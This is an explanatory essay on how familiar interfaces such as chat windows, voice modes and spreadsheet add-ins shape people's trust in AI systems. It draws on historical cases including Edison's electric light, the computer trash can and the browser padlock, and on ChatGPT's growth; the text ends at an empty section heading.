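# Familiar interfaces and misplaced trust in capable AI systems

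## What is a familiar form, and what is well-placed trust?

Most people encounter artificial intelligence through a kind of interface they already know, such as a chat window, a spoken conversation, or a button in a program they have used for years. A new system's familiar form is the known kind of interface through which a company presents it, and one system can have several.

The US company Anthropic develops a family of AI models called Claude. A bakery owner who wants to know how a 10% rise in the price of flour would affect this year's profit can type the question into Claude's chat window, ask it aloud, or open her accounts workbook and use an add-in that puts Claude in a panel beside the cells. According to Anthropic's *Think through hard problems in voice mode* (2026), spoken conversations have since July 2026 run on models that are also available in typed chat, in the fastest version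 of each, and users can switch between typing and talking without starting over. The add-in offers a subset of the chat app's models, as Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* explains. So the same model can work on the question in all three places. Yet she may well question the typed answer, accept the spoken one and copy the one from the workbook into her tax return. Anthropic advises against using the add-in for audit-critical calculations without checking them, a warning that ordinary spreadsheet functions such as SUM don't carry.

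### Borrowed looks and borrowed promises

A skeuomorph is an object that keeps features that only its predecessor needed. Potters have pressed pellets of clay onto pots to imitate the rivets on metal ones, and software companies have drawn paper bindings on digital calendars. An interface metaphor goes further, because designers use it to get users to treat a system as something they already know. The standard example is the computer desktop, where someone who knows that paper goes into folders can guess much of what to do.

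Guesses like these come from a mental model, a user's working idea of how a system behaves. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report from the days of typed commands, distinguishes this from rote knowledge. Someone who has only memorised the command for printing a file can print one, but is stuck when anything goes wrong. A mental model lets her "run" an action in her head and predict the result before deciding whether to take it. People learning a system may start from an analogy. A familiar form supplies one, so newcomers have a model to run before they have used the system.

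Whether a familiar form gives users a good model of a system depends on what the designers borrowed. Sometimes they borrow only a look. Most electric cars have a front grille, though the motor needs little air, and no driver plans a journey differently because of it. Other borrowed features imply a promise about how the system behaves. A folder icon leads people to expect that what they put inside will still be there tomorrow, and it generally is. The padlock icon in web browsers is a harder case. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) describes the human-like presentation of AI chat systems as "a set of claims and implicit propositions about capability, purpose, and role". It is a design essay without an experiment, so it is better evidence of what the interfaces contain than of what users conclude from them. A rough test for telling a look from a promise is whether users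 would predict anything different about the system if the feature were removed.

### What chat, voice and tools borrow

Chat windows take their layout from messaging apps. The inherited parts that So and colleagues list are alternating turns, text that streams onto the screen as if someone were speaking it, blinking dots and spinners, and artificial "thinking" delays. In January 2026 ChatGPT greeted users with "Where should we begin?", while Claude's reminder that it is an AI and can make mistakes sat below the text box in the smallest type on the screen. Between friends, dots mean that someone is writing a reply, and a long pause suggests care or perhaps reluctance. The delays in current systems aren't all artificial, because many of these systems generate long stretches of working before they answer. But a friend's hesitation also hints at doubt, and a user who reads the model's pause that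 way is guessing.

More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through voice or dictation. Voice products copy the timing and tone of speech. The model that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes can listen and speak at once, says "mhmm" or "got it", and stays quiet while the user thinks. The timing took a good deal of engineering because people hand over turns in a fraction of a second. Uberti and Malkani's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* explains that older systems relied on a small "turn detector", which cut users off when it guessed too soon and felt sluggish when it guessed too late. OpenAI says the murmurs are meant to let users know that ChatGPT is following along. In human conversation, the person who murmurs is also the one who answers. In GPT‑Live, a fast conversational model produces the murmur and passes harder questions to another model, at launch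 GPT‑5.5, which works in the background. The first model may track the conversation well, but its "mhmm" is poor evidence about the second.

When an AI system borrows the form of an ordinary tool, the borrowing is less visible, because users carry over an expectation of repeatable results. A spreadsheet formula gives the same output for the same inputs and updates when an input changes. In Google Sheets, users can type =AI("…", A2) into a cell as they would a formula, then press "Generate and Insert". If someone later edits A2, the AI cell keeps its old text and shows an out-of-sync state until the user refreshes it (Google, 2025). Microsoft warned that a similar Excel function, COPILOT, might return different results on recalculation, and told users to choose native formulas for any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility. The company withdrew the function in September 2026, and Microsoft's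 *COPILOT Function* now directs people to a chat panel.

Some spreadsheet AI preserves more of the repeatability people expect from a spreadsheet. The add-in described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026) writes ordinary formulas into the workbook, and Excel does the arithmetic. The calculations are therefore as repeatable as ever, but the model's choice of formula may not be.

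### How a language model differs from a person or a tool

A large language model is an AI system that developers first train to continue text, using very large amounts of it, and then train further to act as an assistant. It answers a question by repeatedly computing which fragments of text could plausibly come next, picking one, and adding it to the text so far. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

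*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that models deliver invented content in the same confident prose as facts, which removes a warning sign that readers depend on with people. It cites the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that did not exist. A model may also do well on one task and fail on another that looks similar or easier. A spreadsheet's menus show roughly what the program can do, but an empty text box accepts anything, and a model will usually produce something in reply. Ibrahim and colleagues think this versatility fosters an "illusion of universal competence".

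The model can also change while the form stays the same, which tends to make people expect too little. Until July 2026, Claude's voice mode ran only on Haiku, which Anthropic had chosen for speed and which it said kept conversations "quick, but not always deep". A user who noticed this in June would have been right, but would have underrated the system if she still believed it in August. OpenAI reported that scores on its internal test of investment-banking work rose from 43.7% with GPT‑5 to 87.3% with GPT‑5.4 Thinking, the model behind its Excel add-in at launch. Two months later, it replaced that model with GPT‑5.5.

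### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Over-reliance means accepting its wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting, or never seeking, its right ones. This distinction predates chatbots. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by John Lee and Katrina See, starts from the problem that people often fail to rely on automation appropriately. Lee and See call over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse.

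Suppose a user asks a model 100 questions and it answers 80 correctly. She accepts all 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, so her over-reliance is 75%. A more suspicious user sees the same 100 answers and accepts 50 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting user | 80 | 15 | 75% | 0% |
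| Suspicious user | 50 | 2 | 10% | 37.5% |

Of the 95 answers the trusting user accepted, 80 were right, or 84%, which seems sensible. But over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that a user accepts, and she accepted 15 of 20, or 75%. This rate doesn't necessarily fall as models improve. If the model had been right 99 times out of 100 and she had accepted every answer, her over-reliance would have been 100%, based on a single error. Ibrahim and colleagues expect the remaining errors of more capable systems to be harder to spot, because the output around them is more convincing.

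Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used essentially the count above. Another ten used a stricter one, in which people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. This excludes cases where someone had already reached the same wrong answer as the AI. Suppose that was true of 6 of the trusting user's 15 bad acceptances, and that in the other 9 she switched from a correct answer. If she had also started out right on the 5 wrong answers she rejected, then bad advice changed her correct answer 9 times out of 14, or 64%, compared with 75% by the first method.

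Published rates of misplaced trust are hard to interpret without knowing what they are percentages of. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice drawn from more than one kind of data, participants correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time, and 37.7% when the advice came with an explanation, a difference well within chance. Roughly six in ten wrong recommendations therefore went uncorrected. The quiz-style experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found far lower rates, with under-reliance higher than over-reliance. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to get help from an AI, and AI advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The rate at which they were misled rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer. Under-reliance gets less study, as *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes, though it can do as much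 harm, and some people are reluctant to rely even on models that are substantially more accurate than humans.

All these counts assume that a user either accepts or rejects an answer. Lee and See acknowledged in 2004 that reliance is often a matter of degree, and this is especially clear in conversation with a language model. Someone may keep one paragraph of a draft, rewrite two and absorb its framing without noticing. Experimenters can extend the method to longer work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people judged whole drafts, some of which contained errors, and rejecting an error-free draft counted as under-reliance. But this method needs a known correct answer, which nobody has for career advice or a difficult letter to a relative.

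### What people say and what they do

Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action, and a person can easily have one without the other. Someone short of time may use an answer she doubts, while someone else may think highly of a system and never open it. Researchers usually measure stated trust with a questionnaire. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), for example, had participants rate on a seven-point scale whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. It also had them flag errors in the system's reasoning, because a trust rating may not reflect how carefully someone checks that reasoning.

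*Critical or Compliant?* draws on earlier research that found self-reported trust does not reliably predict how people engage with a system. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, this is partly because trust guides people's intention to rely on a system, but whether they actually do so also depends on factors such as saving time or reducing workload. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may also report strong trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

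This gap limits what surveys can establish. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of the British public surveyed reported at least some trust in information from language models on elections, public services, climate change, legal matters and health, compared with 38% on personal relationships. Regular users reported more trust on every topic, which could mean that use increases trust or that people who trust the systems use them more. The figures cannot show whether anyone accepted a wrong answer about their health. Records of real conversations show what users typed after an answer but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, reveal little about their private beliefs or later decisions.

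### Two claims about familiar forms

Critics and supporters of familiar packaging tend to conflate two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that familiar forms speed adoption. Large numbers of users are not enough to show this, because a useful system would attract users in almost any form. Showing it requires a comparison with a similar system in a less familiar form. The second claim is that familiar forms distort trust, so that people's reliance on a system matches its actual reliability less well than it otherwise would.

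A form can raise trust without distorting it. Suppose a friendlier interface leads the suspicious user to accept 75 of the 80 right answers and 3 of the 20 wrong ones. Her under-reliance falls from 37.5% to about 6%, while her over-reliance rises from 10% to 15%. For most purposes that is a good trade, though perhaps not if the questions concern drug doses. If the interface had instead made her more willing to accept right and wrong answers alike, she would only have become easier to persuade. An experiment on the second claim has to hold the answers fixed, change the form and report both rates, because a higher trust score alone is compatible with either outcome.

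## What happened when earlier inventions imitated what they replaced?

Designers borrowed familiar forms long before AI. Edison's electric light, the computer desktop and the padlock in web browsers are well-documented cases, and they are relevant to both adoption and trust.

### Edison's electric light

In late 1878 the New York *Sun* published Thomas Edison's plan to replace gaslight in lower Manhattan. Edison did not yet have a working lamp, but the Thomas Edison Papers' *Conceiving the system* describes the system he already had in mind. Current would run through underground mains, as gas did. Inside buildings, the wires would pass through the existing gas pipes to lamps in converted gas fixtures, and customers would pay by meter.

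Edison deliberately modeled his electric light on gas lighting. He walked the streets noting how people used gas and how companies metered it, and according to Commonplace's *Fiat Lux, or Who Invited Thomas Edison to the Tea Party?* he filled hundreds of notebook pages with the details. He wrote in his notebooks that he aimed to imitate everything gas did, and he told the public that the new light would serve "precisely the same purposes in domestic use as gaslights".

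Gas lighting also shaped the engineering of electric lighting. People were used to turning each gas lamp on and off separately, which was one reason to wire electric lamps in parallel, with each on its own branch of the circuit. (Another was that Edison's early lamps had a regulator that briefly cut them out of the circuit to stop them melting.) But in a parallel system the mains carry the current for every lamp, and a wire loses energy as heat in proportion to the square of the current. Copper mains thick enough to cut the losses would have been ruinously expensive, so Edison turned to lamps with high resistance. At twice the voltage, a lamp with four times the resistance uses the same power but half the current, so the mains can have a quarter of the cross-section without wasting any more energy.

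Some of the imitation was expensive. Edison gave his lamps roughly the brightness of gaslight, incorporated his business as a gas company, and built meters similar to gas meters "at enormous expense", according to *When innovations meet institutions*, AcaWiki's summary of a 2001 paper by Andrew Hargadon and Yellowlees Douglas. One meter from the system he opened at Pearl Street in 1882 survives, and The Henry Ford's *Electricity?—I'll take a pound…* (2005) describes it as a chemical device for installations of up to 25 lamps. Edison's team had to devise its own measuring instruments and everything else in the system, down to the wire insulation.

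Hargadon and Douglas call this approach robust design. A robust design has enough familiar detail for people to understand immediately what a new thing is for and how to interact with it, but leaves it free to develop in ways its predecessor could not. Designers therefore have to decide which features to present as familiar, which to present as new, and which to play down. The paper's later example is TiVo, a digital video recorder that ran on Linux and could do far more than a VCR. The company pitched it as a slightly better VCR.

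The system behind the electric light later changed a great deal. Millard explains in *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems* that Edison's direct current, at 110 volts, could not economically travel more than about a mile. His first stations therefore sat in the middle of the districts they served, and the one at Pearl Street was behind a narrow shopfront. Alternating current later allowed companies to build huge stations outside the cities and send power in at high voltage, while customers still used a lamp on a switch. This fits the idea of robust design rather well, except that Edison fought alternating current. His engineers electrocuted dogs, calves and horses to show how dangerous it was.

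It is unclear how much electric light's resemblance to gas sped its adoption. In *Designing the Revolution*, Hargadon argues that an innovation's fate depends less on technical superiority than on the details of its design. But Edison also won customers in other ways. His company published 65 stories about hotel guests killed by gas. In December 1879 his business adviser brought New York's mayor and aldermen to the laboratory by special train, showed them streets lit by electricity and served them a banquet from Delmonico's. Edison had his contract by the end of the evening. Some of the copied features may also have helped for reasons unrelated to familiarity. Reusing a customer's gas fixtures, for example, saves money.

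Hargadon and Douglas contrast Edison's electric light with two failures, his phonograph and the early online service Prodigy, which they consider too radical for people to make sense of. Both differ from electric lighting in far more than familiarity. Inventions that imitated what they replaced have also failed. In 1901 the makers of the Phelps tractor gave it reins. Farmers pulled one rein to steer, loosened both to go forward, drew them back to stop, and pulled harder to reverse. Gentner and Nielsen (1996), in a critique of the Macintosh interface, call the tractor a dead end. Nobody sold Edison's light in an unfamiliar form alongside the gas-like one, so we can't tell how much the resemblance helped. For the same reason, it is hard to tell how much a familiar interface contributed to ChatGPT's rapid growth.

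The resemblance to gas was a poor guide to the dangers of electricity. A gas customer could see a flame and usually smell a leak, but Millard notes that people did not know a current was there until they touched a live conductor. Edison dealt with this mostly through engineering. He kept the voltage low, partly because higher voltages gave worse shocks, and he invented a fuse that cut off the current automatically. Millard believes the first installations would have been doomed without it. The fuse protected customers from many of the consequences of continuing to think of electricity as a cleaner sort of gas.

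### How a desktop teaches

Edison's customers needed to learn very little, but a computer user in the early 1980s had to learn a whole system. The Xerox Star, an office computer that inspired the Macintosh and Windows, presented that system as an office. Hudson's *Metaphor in User Interface Design* uses structure mapping, a theory from psychology, to explain why this can work. On this theory, an analogy carries over the relationships between things but not their appearance. When Ernest Rutherford compared the hydrogen atom to the solar system, the useful part was that small bodies go round a large one, and the sun's colour and heat were irrelevant.

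A diagram from Hudson's company, Syntagm, shows relationships in a mid-1970s office, such as "in-tray receives document" and "filing cabinet stores folder". Suppose a clerk sits down at a Star for the first time. She recognises the picture of a folder and recalls what folders do in her office. She assumes that a letter she puts in the on-screen folder will stay there and move with the folder. She tries it, and it works. She now has a mental model that lets her make correct predictions without having learned anything about disks or directories.

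Lotus Organizer, a diary program from 1991, copied the appearance of a ring binder. The rings took up space in the middle of the screen, and users had to click an icon to unfold the year planner. The section tabs moved from one side to the other when users turned the pages, which is unavoidable only in a paper binder. Hudson complains that the only useful things the program took from the binder were the tabs and the knowledge that an organiser has an address section, a diary and a planner.

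Others doubted the value of even a good analogy. In *Analogy considered harmful*, Halasz and Moran (1982) criticized the common advice to introduce a computer by comparing it with something the user knows, such as a filing cabinet for the file system. They held that for something as complex as a computer, such analogies can limit people's understanding or mislead them. The disagreement is partly about timing. The filing cabinet analogy helps a new user, who would otherwise have no model of the file system, but a year later she may still be relying on it when she should be reasoning about the computer itself.

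Gentner and Nielsen divide the problems with such imitation into three kinds, which they illustrate by comparing a word processor to a typewriter. The new system may have features that the old one lacked, and someone who thinks of a typewriter won't look for the "replace" command. It may lack features that the old one had, such as the ability to fill in a printed form. Or a feature may work differently in the two systems. In a word processor, for example, blank space can be made of spaces, tabs or line breaks, which look identical on the page.

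Users discover some of these mismatches sooner than others. A typist who needs to fill in a printed form learns within a minute that the word processor can't help her. One who never looks for the "replace" command may correct a name by hand 40 times and still be satisfied with the program. This is a kind of under-reliance, and it produces no error message. Using spaces to line up columns causes trouble later, when someone changes the font and the columns fall out of line.

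A metaphor can also limit designers. Gentner and Nielsen admit that they gave Sun's online documentation the form of a book, partly because the text came from printed manuals, and that this kept them from letting readers reorder the chapters by relevance after a search. They also expected metaphors to save less training over time, because the next generation would learn on computers and have no office habits to transfer. They were at least partly right, since many people now know folders mainly from screens and learn nothing from the comparison with paper ones. Nielsen later took a more favorable view. In *Metaphor in UX Design*, he describes a metaphor as a scaffold that helps users build a working model of a system.

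### The trash can that didn't erase

Like an office wastebasket, the Macintosh trash can let people take things back out until someone emptied it. Gentner and Nielsen point out, however, that the computer kept a separate trash container for each disk but showed them all as one can, because an office has one wastebasket. Users who emptied the trash to free space on a floppy disk therefore also lost whatever they had thrown away from the hard disk.

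The larger problem was that emptying the trash left most of the data on the disk. Deleting a file normally removes only the record of where the file is, and the contents remain until something else overwrites them. A wastebasket suggests more than that, because someone who sees an empty one can reasonably conclude that the papers are gone.

Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, two graduate students at MIT, measured how much data people left on used disk drives. They bought 158 for less than $1,000 from eBay and other second-hand sources, and published their findings in 2003. According to MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers*, owners had properly wiped only 12 of the 129 drives that worked. CBS News' *Haunted By Ghosts Of Hard Drives Past* reports that 69 had recoverable files and 49 held significant personal information, including medical correspondence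 and love letters. One drive, apparently from a cash machine in Illinois, contained a year of transactions.

On many of the disks, someone had deleted the files that would normally be in the "My Documents" folder, and a simple "undelete" program recovered them. Apparently these people believed that deleting meant erasing. But the trash can doesn't explain all the data left on the disks. On 28 of the drives, the owners had made little or no attempt to erase anything. Sellers had formatted roughly 60% of the drives, but the Windows "format" command was also misleadingly named, because it read every block to check that it still worked and did not overwrite them all. One formatted disk held more than 5,000 credit card numbers.

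Garfinkel and Shelat could only suggest explanations for what they found, because a disk holds no record of what its owner believed. In *Concerned but Ineffective*, Ceci, Khan and colleagues (2021) asked device owners directly. They surveyed 131 people who had recently listed something for sale online and interviewed 35 of them. Of the interviewees, 34% (about a dozen people) had deleted some or all of their data by hand and considered this secure. The researchers identified misleading deletion screens as one of the causes. The percentage may not hold for the public, because the sample was small and the researchers deliberately chose interviewees who had got rid of several types of device.

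Ceci and colleagues also found the opposite mistake. Most respondents (61%) used the "factory reset" command, but 57% thought it extremely likely that an expert could still recover their data. Of the 95 people who had kept an old device, 33 gave privacy as the main reason. Some were probably too cautious. On an iPhone, "Erase All Content and Settings" destroys the encryption keys, making personal data inaccessible. On several Android devices, though, earlier researchers had found that a reset failed to remove everything, and an owner can't tell by looking at a reset phone whether its data is gone.

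Erasing files completely whenever users emptied the trash would have caused other problems. In *Complete Delete vs. Time Machine Computing* (2007), Garfinkel points out that users want to be able to destroy data for good and also to recover what they deleted by accident. CSO Magazine reported in 2004 that Apple offered both options in Mac OS 10.3, with an "Empty Trash" command and a "Secure Empty Trash" command that overwrote every block of the deleted files. The second label is also useful because it gives users reason to wonder what the first command leaves behind.

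### The browser padlock

The padlock icon in web browsers borrowed the meaning of a physical lock, though it didn't replace one. It showed that a site was using HTTPS, which encrypts the connection so that third parties can't read or alter the data sent over it. The icon didn't show who ran the site, so it could also appear on a fake bank site whose connection was encrypted.

*It builds trust with the customers*, by the Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, reports a survey of 1,880 American users of Google's Chrome browser about what its padlock meant. Respondents could choose several meanings. Seventy per cent chose the correct one, that the connection to the site is secure, but 74% chose "the website is secure" and 51% thought it was safe to enter data there. Only 11% chose the correct meaning alone.

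The paper applies a strict standard in counting the other 89% as having misconceptions. That figure includes the 59% who knew that the padlock meant a secure connection but expected something more, and some of them may have read the loose phrase "the website is secure" as meaning much the same thing. A more generous standard would still count the remaining 30% of users, who did not mention connection security at all and expected other protections, such as protection from phishing sites, which impersonate real ones to steal passwords.

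Before asking about meanings, von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed respondents a picture of an unfamiliar online shop and asked whether they would probably continue with an order. Each respondent was randomly assigned to see the padlock, a "tune" icon of the kind that usually marks settings, or no icon beside the address.

| | Padlock | Tune icon | No icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would probably continue | 74% | 53% | 50% |
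| Mentioned the padlock or its absence | 44% | 23% | 26% |
| Would continue, among those who mentioned it | 89% | 21% | 17% |
| Would continue, among those who did not | 63% | about 63% | 61% |

The bottom row shows that the icon made almost no difference among people who didn't mention the padlock. (The row's middle figure is calculated from the others in that column.) The whole drop seems to come from a minority who looked for the padlock and took its absence as a bad sign. However, people sorted themselves into these groups, so the comparison between rows is less reliable than the one between columns. When the researchers then showed everyone Chrome's information panel, which stated that the connection was secure, 78% of the people who had noticed the padlock was missing said they would continue. The panel's wording was more precise than an icon, but it still gave no information about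 whether the shop would send the goods.

This experiment can't show whether the padlock made trust worse, because the shop in the picture was legitimate. Removing the padlock made people more likely to walk away from an honest seller, which is under-reliance. To measure over-reliance, the researchers would also have needed a dishonest shop. They cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues that comes closer, in which more participants clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when the browser showed signs of HTTPS. They also cite a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues, in which every participant in a simulated banking task typed in a password even after the padlock had disappeared. So a missing padlock may alarm people much less in practice than in a survey that asks them to judge a shop's security.

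Meanwhile, the padlock was losing what value it had as evidence that a site could be trusted. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) reports that only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS in 2013. Ten years later, more than 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used it, and so did nearly all phishing sites. When encryption was rare, a padlock at least showed that someone had made an effort to secure the site. The icon had stayed the same for decades, but once honest and dishonest sites both had it, it could not help people tell them apart. In 2019, the FBI told the public not to trust a site just because it had a lock icon, according to iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*.

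Google had been planning to drop the padlock for years. Chromium Blog's *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* (2018) stated the principle that users should expect the web to be safe by default and see a warning when it isn't. A 2016 redesign of the icon had not corrected the misunderstanding. In September 2023, with version 117, Chrome replaced the padlock with a tune icon on desktop computers and Android phones. It still marked unencrypted pages as "not secure", and it moved the lock into the panel that the new icon opens, next to text about the connection.

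The field results were better than the survey had suggested. In the survey, fewer people clicked on the tune icon than on the padlock to learn more about the shop, by 40% to 50%. Google reported that in live use, people opened the panel more often with the new icon and expressed no confusion. But it gave no figures, and opening a settings panel more often doesn't show that anyone became better at avoiding fraud.

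### Mismatches people can see

Clumsy imitations often do little harm to trust, because ordinary use shows people where the system differs from what its form suggests. In 1998 IBM proposed a style called RealThings, in which programs would look like the physical objects they replaced. To make a call with its demonstration telephone, users had to click on a picture of the handset. Floriana Grasso, a lecturer at the University of Liverpool, objected that this made the program's functions less clear than a labelled button would have. That is a real drawback, but a user who can't find how to place a call knows that she is stuck. A farmer driving a tractor with reins would likewise discover its limits on his first day in the field.

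A hidden mismatch doesn't show up in ordinary use. An emptied trash can on a computer looks the same whether or not the data is gone, and the browser padlock looks the same on a fake shop's site as on a real one. Someone who relies on either symbol gets no correction, and each time nothing goes wrong she has a little more reason to trust it.

Interfaces without pictures can also hide how a system differs from what it imitates. Erickson's *Working with Interface Metaphors* gives the example of voice mail. A caller who hears the recipient's voice asking for a message assumes that she has reached the recipient's answering machine and that her message has arrived. In the system he describes, an intermediary has the message and still has to forward it. Erickson suggests having someone else record the greeting and promise to pass the message on, which gives callers a more accurate idea of how the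 system works without changing the equipment. Names can also create expectations about what a system will do, as with Tesla's "Autopilot".

The distinction between visible and hidden mismatches works well for these cases, but it needs two qualifications. First, a visible mismatch is safer only if people can detect it before it harms them. The Macintosh users who emptied the trash for the sake of a floppy disk could see that their other files were gone only when it was too late. Second, a hidden mismatch is not necessarily harmful. Few users could check how a computer stores a folder's contents, and they don't need to, because folders generally work as expected. The electric current in a wall was also hidden, but the fuse limited the damage.

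Hidden mismatches don't always lead to too much trust. The typist who never finds "replace" expects too little of her word processor. The phone owner who keeps an old handset in a drawer because she doubts the reset works may also expect too little of it. People who cannot check a system have to judge it by something else, such as its form, a rumour, or a bad experience with a different product. A reassuring form pushes them towards trust, but rumours and bad experiences can counteract it.

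The trash can and the padlock are famous because researchers found harm and looked for its cause. A hidden mismatch that never hurt anyone would probably go unrecorded, so this list will make hidden mismatches look more dangerous than they are on average. Only the padlock case has a comparison group, and that experiment measured what people said they would do in an imaginary shop. A proper test of the trash can would give some people the usual icon and others a command called "Remove from list", then compare how many in each group wiped their disks before selling them.

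## Did the chat window speed the adoption of AI?

OpenAI offered its language models to developers for more than two years before it put one in a chat window for the public, so ChatGPT allows a before-and-after comparison that Edison's light does not. In June 2020 the company released GPT‑3 through an API, which let other companies' software send text to the model and receive a continuation. ChatGPT opened on 30 November 2022. The technology had changed only modestly since GPT‑3, but the public response was far bigger.

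### The same technology without the window

By March 2021 more than 300 applications ran on GPT‑3 and tens of thousands of developers were building with it, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalls in Sequoia's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025) that Silicon Valley was interested but "the world didn't care". The only real businesses he remembers anyone building on GPT‑3 sold copywriting. He also noticed that people loved talking to the model in the Playground, a web page for testing it, even though it was "terrible at chat".

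The early models were awkward to use because they continued whatever text they received. A bare question might produce more questions, so a developer who wanted an answer had to write an opening that an answer would naturally follow. OpenAI then trained models further to follow instructions, which produced InstructGPT. When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) called the new model a "sibling" of InstructGPT and said it had used the same training methods, with slight differences in data collection.

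Text-davinci-003 was even more similar to ChatGPT, and OpenAI announced it two days before ChatGPT (VentureBeat, 2022). It belonged to the same GPT‑3.5 series, and OpenAI had also trained it on human feedback, but it was available only through the API. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that an instruction-following model from shortly before the launch would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT with a "chat wrapper". He probably meant text-davinci-003. He thought the model was good at poetry but worse at facts and at knowing its own limitations.

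OpenAI's staff did not expect much from ChatGPT. Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that they saw it as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology, and quotes Liam Fedus, a scientist there, as not wanting to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance". Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), but OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days.

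Altman had been more hopeful than most of his colleagues. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he says he wanted a chat product partly because texting is what young people mostly do. He made the decision, and this reason appeals to the familiarity of the form, but he gave it more than two years after the product had succeeded. The Playground is better evidence, because developers used this text-completion tool for conversation before OpenAI had made the model good at it. However, developers who seek out an experimental language model are an unusual group.

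### What else changed in November 2022

ChatGPT was free and needed no set-up, whereas the API was a commercial product for people building software. From November 2021, developers in supported countries could already sign up for the API without a waiting list and try the models in an improved Playground (OpenAI, 2021). But OpenAI still reviewed their applications before they went live.

Those reviews make the comparison much harder, because OpenAI had been restricting chatbots. *Is it allowed if I use the API*, an undated answer on its developer forum, rules out open-ended conversational AI because people might become attached to it, misuse it, or ask it for medical or legal advice. In another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complains that the rules had disallowed an app halfway through development. Futurism reported the case of Jason Rohrer, whose Project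 December let people design their own GPT‑3 chatbots. One man made his resemble his dead fiancée. OpenAI told Rohrer to water the project down or close it. The public's indifference to GPT‑3 is therefore weak evidence of whether people wanted a chatbot, since OpenAI was keeping many of them off the market.

When ChatGPT launched, people couldn't easily get a capable chatbot elsewhere. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* notes that DeepMind had decided not to release its chatbot, Sparrow, for safety reasons, and that Google had LaMDA in limited testing. Some of ChatGPT's early success may have come from being open to the public.

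The chat form also changed the model. OpenAI's earlier models were meant to complete text helpfully, and Schulman says this confused both the models and the people who wrote and graded examples for them. Almost everyone had some idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so once the task was a conversation, the trainers found it easier to judge what the model was supposed to do, and its behaviour became more sensible and consistent. OpenAI also rewrote its InstructGPT data as dialogue. The chat form had therefore helped the trainers before the public saw it, and part of the model's apparent improvement came from the form.

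The effect of publicity is harder to separate from that of the chat window. OpenAI launched ChatGPT so quietly that many employees missed it. Altman says that usage surged each day and broke the servers, fell each night, which convinced colleagues the craze was over, and peaked higher the next day. This pattern would be expected if people were hearing about ChatGPT from each other. The chat window may have contributed to this word of mouth, because amusing exchanges make good screenshots, but nobody has measured how much.

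In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had a viral success with a chatbot, although anyone could already chat with ChatGPT. Altman attributes this mainly to two decisions. DeepSeek gave free users a leading model, and it showed them the model's reasoning, which OpenAI had kept hidden in its own models. Many people who had used only the free version of ChatGPT had never seen anything as good. Free access to a better model may explain some of the excitement, but the chat window cannot, since both products had one.

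The comparison between the API and ChatGPT shows that a fairly capable model can be available through a developers' interface for years without finding a mass audience, but it can't show how much of the later growth came from the chat window. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to give some visitors text-davinci-003 in a free text-completion box and others the same model in a free chat window, then count how many in each group came back.

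### From a million users to 1.2 billion

By some estimates, ChatGPT had 100 million users by January 2023 (Heaven, 2023, *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from*). Later figures come from OpenAI and count weekly users. Altman's interviewer at Sequoia put the number at over 500 million in 2025, and OpenAI gave 700 million later that year. According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, the company announced 900 million in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by December, over 100 million of them paying.

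The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares that time with the eight and a half years Facebook took. The comparison somewhat favors ChatGPT, because Facebook started in 2004 as a site for college students, before most people had a smartphone.

ChatGPT's growth also slowed and recovered while the chat window stayed in place. It approached a billion weekly users in July 2026, seven months later than OpenAI had planned. *AI丨ChatGPT周活躍用戶將突破10億* (信報財經新聞, Hong Kong, 2026) attributes the delay to competition from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and to disappointment with GPT‑5. By early November the number had risen by 200 million in two months, according to OpenAI's Adam Fry in an interview summarised in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). The familiar interface may have helped people start using ChatGPT, but the quality of the model and its rivals seems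 a likelier explanation for these changes in growth.

### Chat windows that people abandoned

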